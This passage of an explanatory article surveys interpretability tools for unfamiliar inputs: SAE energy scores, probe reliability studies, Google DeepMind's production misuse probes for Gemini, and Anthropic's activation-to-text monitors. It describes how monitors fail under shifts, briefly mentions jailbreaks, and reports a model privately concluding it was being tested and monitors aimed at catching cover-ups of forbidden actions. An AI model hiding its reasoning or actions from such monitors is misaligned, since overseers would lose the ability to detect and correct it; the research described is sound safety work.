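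Suresh and colleagues conclude from MMLU-CF that contamination is not the only reason typos lower scores, which seems right. But typos lower scores less than half as much on MMLU-CF as on MMLU, even though Llama's MMLU-CF questions contained far more typos. Typos may have partly disrupted recall of memorised MMLU questions, or the two tests may differ in some other relevant way. Either way, Llama's 16-point drop is probably not typical of what a few typos do, as the smaller typo effects in *Brittlebench* also suggest.

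### Repairing failures on speech transcripts

If unfamiliar inputs activate the wrong features, training the model to produce the usual ones might help. Suresh and colleagues tried this on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and Spoken-SQuAD, which has the same questions but replaces the passages with speech-recognition transcripts of a computer-generated reading. The transcripts contain misheard names, split words and odd grammar.

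They added small trainable components to the attention blocks of Llama 3.1 8B before layer 19 and left the original weights unchanged. Using 5,000 pairs of passages, they trained these components to move the layer-19 features for a transcript towards the average for clean passages. This training target did not depend on the right answer. They then tested the model on 5,351 other questions and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

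| Passages | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech transcripts | 49.5% | 58.3% | 8.9 points |
| Clean text | 60.0% | 67.9% | 7.9 points |

Training improved the model's performance on clean passages almost as much as on transcripts, so the OOD gap, measured with the same model on both, only shrank from 10.5 points to 9.6. The trained model did almost as well on transcripts as the original model did on clean text, which Suresh and colleagues describe as nearly closing the gap.

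Most of the gain therefore seems to come from something that helps with any passage. For example, the training may have led the model to give shorter answers. Under exact matching, "in the year 1912" is marked wrong if the reference answer is "1912", so a change of style alone can raise the score. To find out how much the features contributed, one could train the same components for the same number of steps without the SAE, perhaps by ordinary fine-tuning on clean passages, and compare the scores. The repair may still be useful to someone who only wants better answers from transcripts, but it is weak evidence that unfamiliar features caused the original errors.

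Suresh and colleagues also used this method against jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) and reduced their success rate against Llama from 46% to 7%.

### Detectors that depend on their own training data

An SAE is a neural network with its own training data, so it can also receive inputs that those data did not cover. This affects the energy score directly, because s and every pᵢ come from the SAE's training data, not the model's. The toy experiment used the same training data for both, but the company Goodfire trained the Llama SAE on chatbot conversations, while Llama was trained on a much wider range of text. An eighteenth-century will might resemble text in Llama's training data but still get a high energy score, because people rarely paste one into a chatbot.

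The score could also miss unfamiliar inputs if the SAE was trained on a kind of text that was rare in the model's own training data. The SAE could then learn to represent the model's unusual activations on that text with few features, which would give those inputs a low score.

Connor Kissane and colleagues showed in 2024 how much an SAE's training data can matter. They studied the direction in a small chat model's activations that controls whether the model refuses a request. SAEs trained on general web text could not represent this direction with a few interpretable features, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did much better.

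Some detectors rely on particular features more heavily than the energy score does. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a method for detecting inputs outside a chosen domain. The method applies a separate SAE to each of several consecutive layers, combines the results across tokens, and records the strongest features in each layer. The pattern from layer to layer serves as a signature of the input. This signature keeps information that a single total discards, but because it is made of top features, it might change when someone merely rewords the input.

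### Probes built on SAE features

Researchers had hoped that SAE features would make probes more reliable on new inputs. An ordinary probe can use anything in the activations that correlates with the right label, even by accident. A probe limited to a few meaningful features might be less likely to rely on accidental correlations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Each dataset had a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. To build each SAE probe, they selected up to 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared the SAE probes with five kinds of ordinary probe.

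When clean training data was plentiful, the method for each dataset was chosen by its performance on validation data. The SAE probe performed best on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including it among the options slightly lowered the average result on the test data. It also gave no overall advantage when training examples were few, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

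They then changed the inputs for eight of the tasks. They translated the text in some, and in others altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary probes generally did better than SAE probes on the changed inputs, though researchers had hoped for the opposite.

One task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC-ROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC-ROC fell to 0.64. They then tested the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature was most active in English and not active at all in French. Its automatically generated description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate only for English text.

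Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the probes had failed because they also used irrelevant features. For the living-room task, one of the eight main features seemed to respond to materials used in scientific experiments. They had a language model rank the features by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC-ROC on changed inputs by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the probes had lost. The main problem was therefore that the relevant features did not respond to the changed inputs.

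An unfamiliarity detector could also miss this kind of failure. If the SAE's training data contained plenty of French, a French sentence about a living room would activate common French features and get a low energy score. The detector would correctly classify the sentence as familiar, but the probe would still miss it.

SAE features helped the researchers spot shortcuts. In a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text, one feature separated the two with an AUC-ROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. A probe that relied on this cue would presumably fail once someone trimmed the endings. But the researchers could also find this shortcut by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at the tokens that triggered it.

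How sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes compare with ordinary probes also depends on how strong the ordinary probes are. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use every token in the prompt but limited ordinary probes to the last one, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of 60 datasets. When the ordinary probes could use every token too, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. An earlier report that SAE probes did better used only one dataset and a weaker baseline.

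Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. It tested probes for harmful requests on kinds of prompts absent from their training data. Ordinary linear probes still worked very well, while probes that used a few SAE features did clearly worse. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. By December 2025, it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to practical problems where it could measure progress, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

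SAEs may still be useful for measuring unfamiliarity, because these results only concern probes for a particular property. The energy score relies on an SAE's failure to describe an unusual input, even though the same failure can hinder a probe. The results also don't show that ordinary probes are reliable under every shift. Huang and colleagues' correctness probes did much worse when the currency symbol changed, and a probe could also fail because part of the model works differently on new inputs, as some of the attention heads in the bracket classifiers did.

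### Probes in production

Despite these problems, probes are attractive for monitoring a model in everyday use because they need very little computation. The model has already computed the activations to produce its answer, so a probe only has to multiply them by a list of weights. Having a second language model read every conversation takes far more computation.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026 by János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes such probes, which are meant to detect attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks. Existing probe designs that worked on short prompts did badly on long ones. Developers can hardly avoid this shift, because users can submit whole books or large collections of code.

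Averaging a probe's token scores can hide a short suspicious passage in a long document. If 20 suspicious tokens score 1 and all the others score 0, the average is 0.2 for a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.0002 for a document of 100,000. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but a longer document is also more likely to contain a harmless token that scores high by chance.

Kramár and colleagues designed probes that handled long inputs better. To handle other shifts, such as conversations with many turns, the probes also needed more varied training data. The best compromise between compute and accuracy was to run a probe on every input and send only the uncertain cases to a language model. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

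This suggests that developers can make a probe reliable for shifts they anticipate by including examples of them in its training data. This helps less with unexpected shifts, which are the main reason for wanting an alarm. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood". Barez and colleagues list failure after deployment and false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of relying on interpretability for safety.

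### What Anthropic's monitors can carry

Anthropic has turned to tools that translate activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like an SAE, it compresses activations and reconstructs them, but the compressed form is a written description instead of a list of feature strengths. One copy of the model writes the description, and another tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction.

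A written description of a model's activations can reveal something nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe can detect only the property its training labels describe. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions showed cases where the model had concluded it was being tested but had not said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods.

That confirmation matters because a description can sound plausible and still be wrong. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. The tool is also a pair of trained language models, so its descriptions may be less accurate on activations unlike its training data.

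Anthropic is interested in such tools largely because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their work internally (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

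Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text. The monitors are meant to catch unwanted behaviour that the model does not put into words, such as an attempt to cover up a forbidden action. They might also reveal that a model is confused by an unfamiliar question, but Anthropic did not build them for that, and a model can be wrong without any internal sign of confusion. Even for their intended purpose, Lindsey describes them as a supplement to reading the model's outputs and reasoning. They can catch some problems that such reading misses, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
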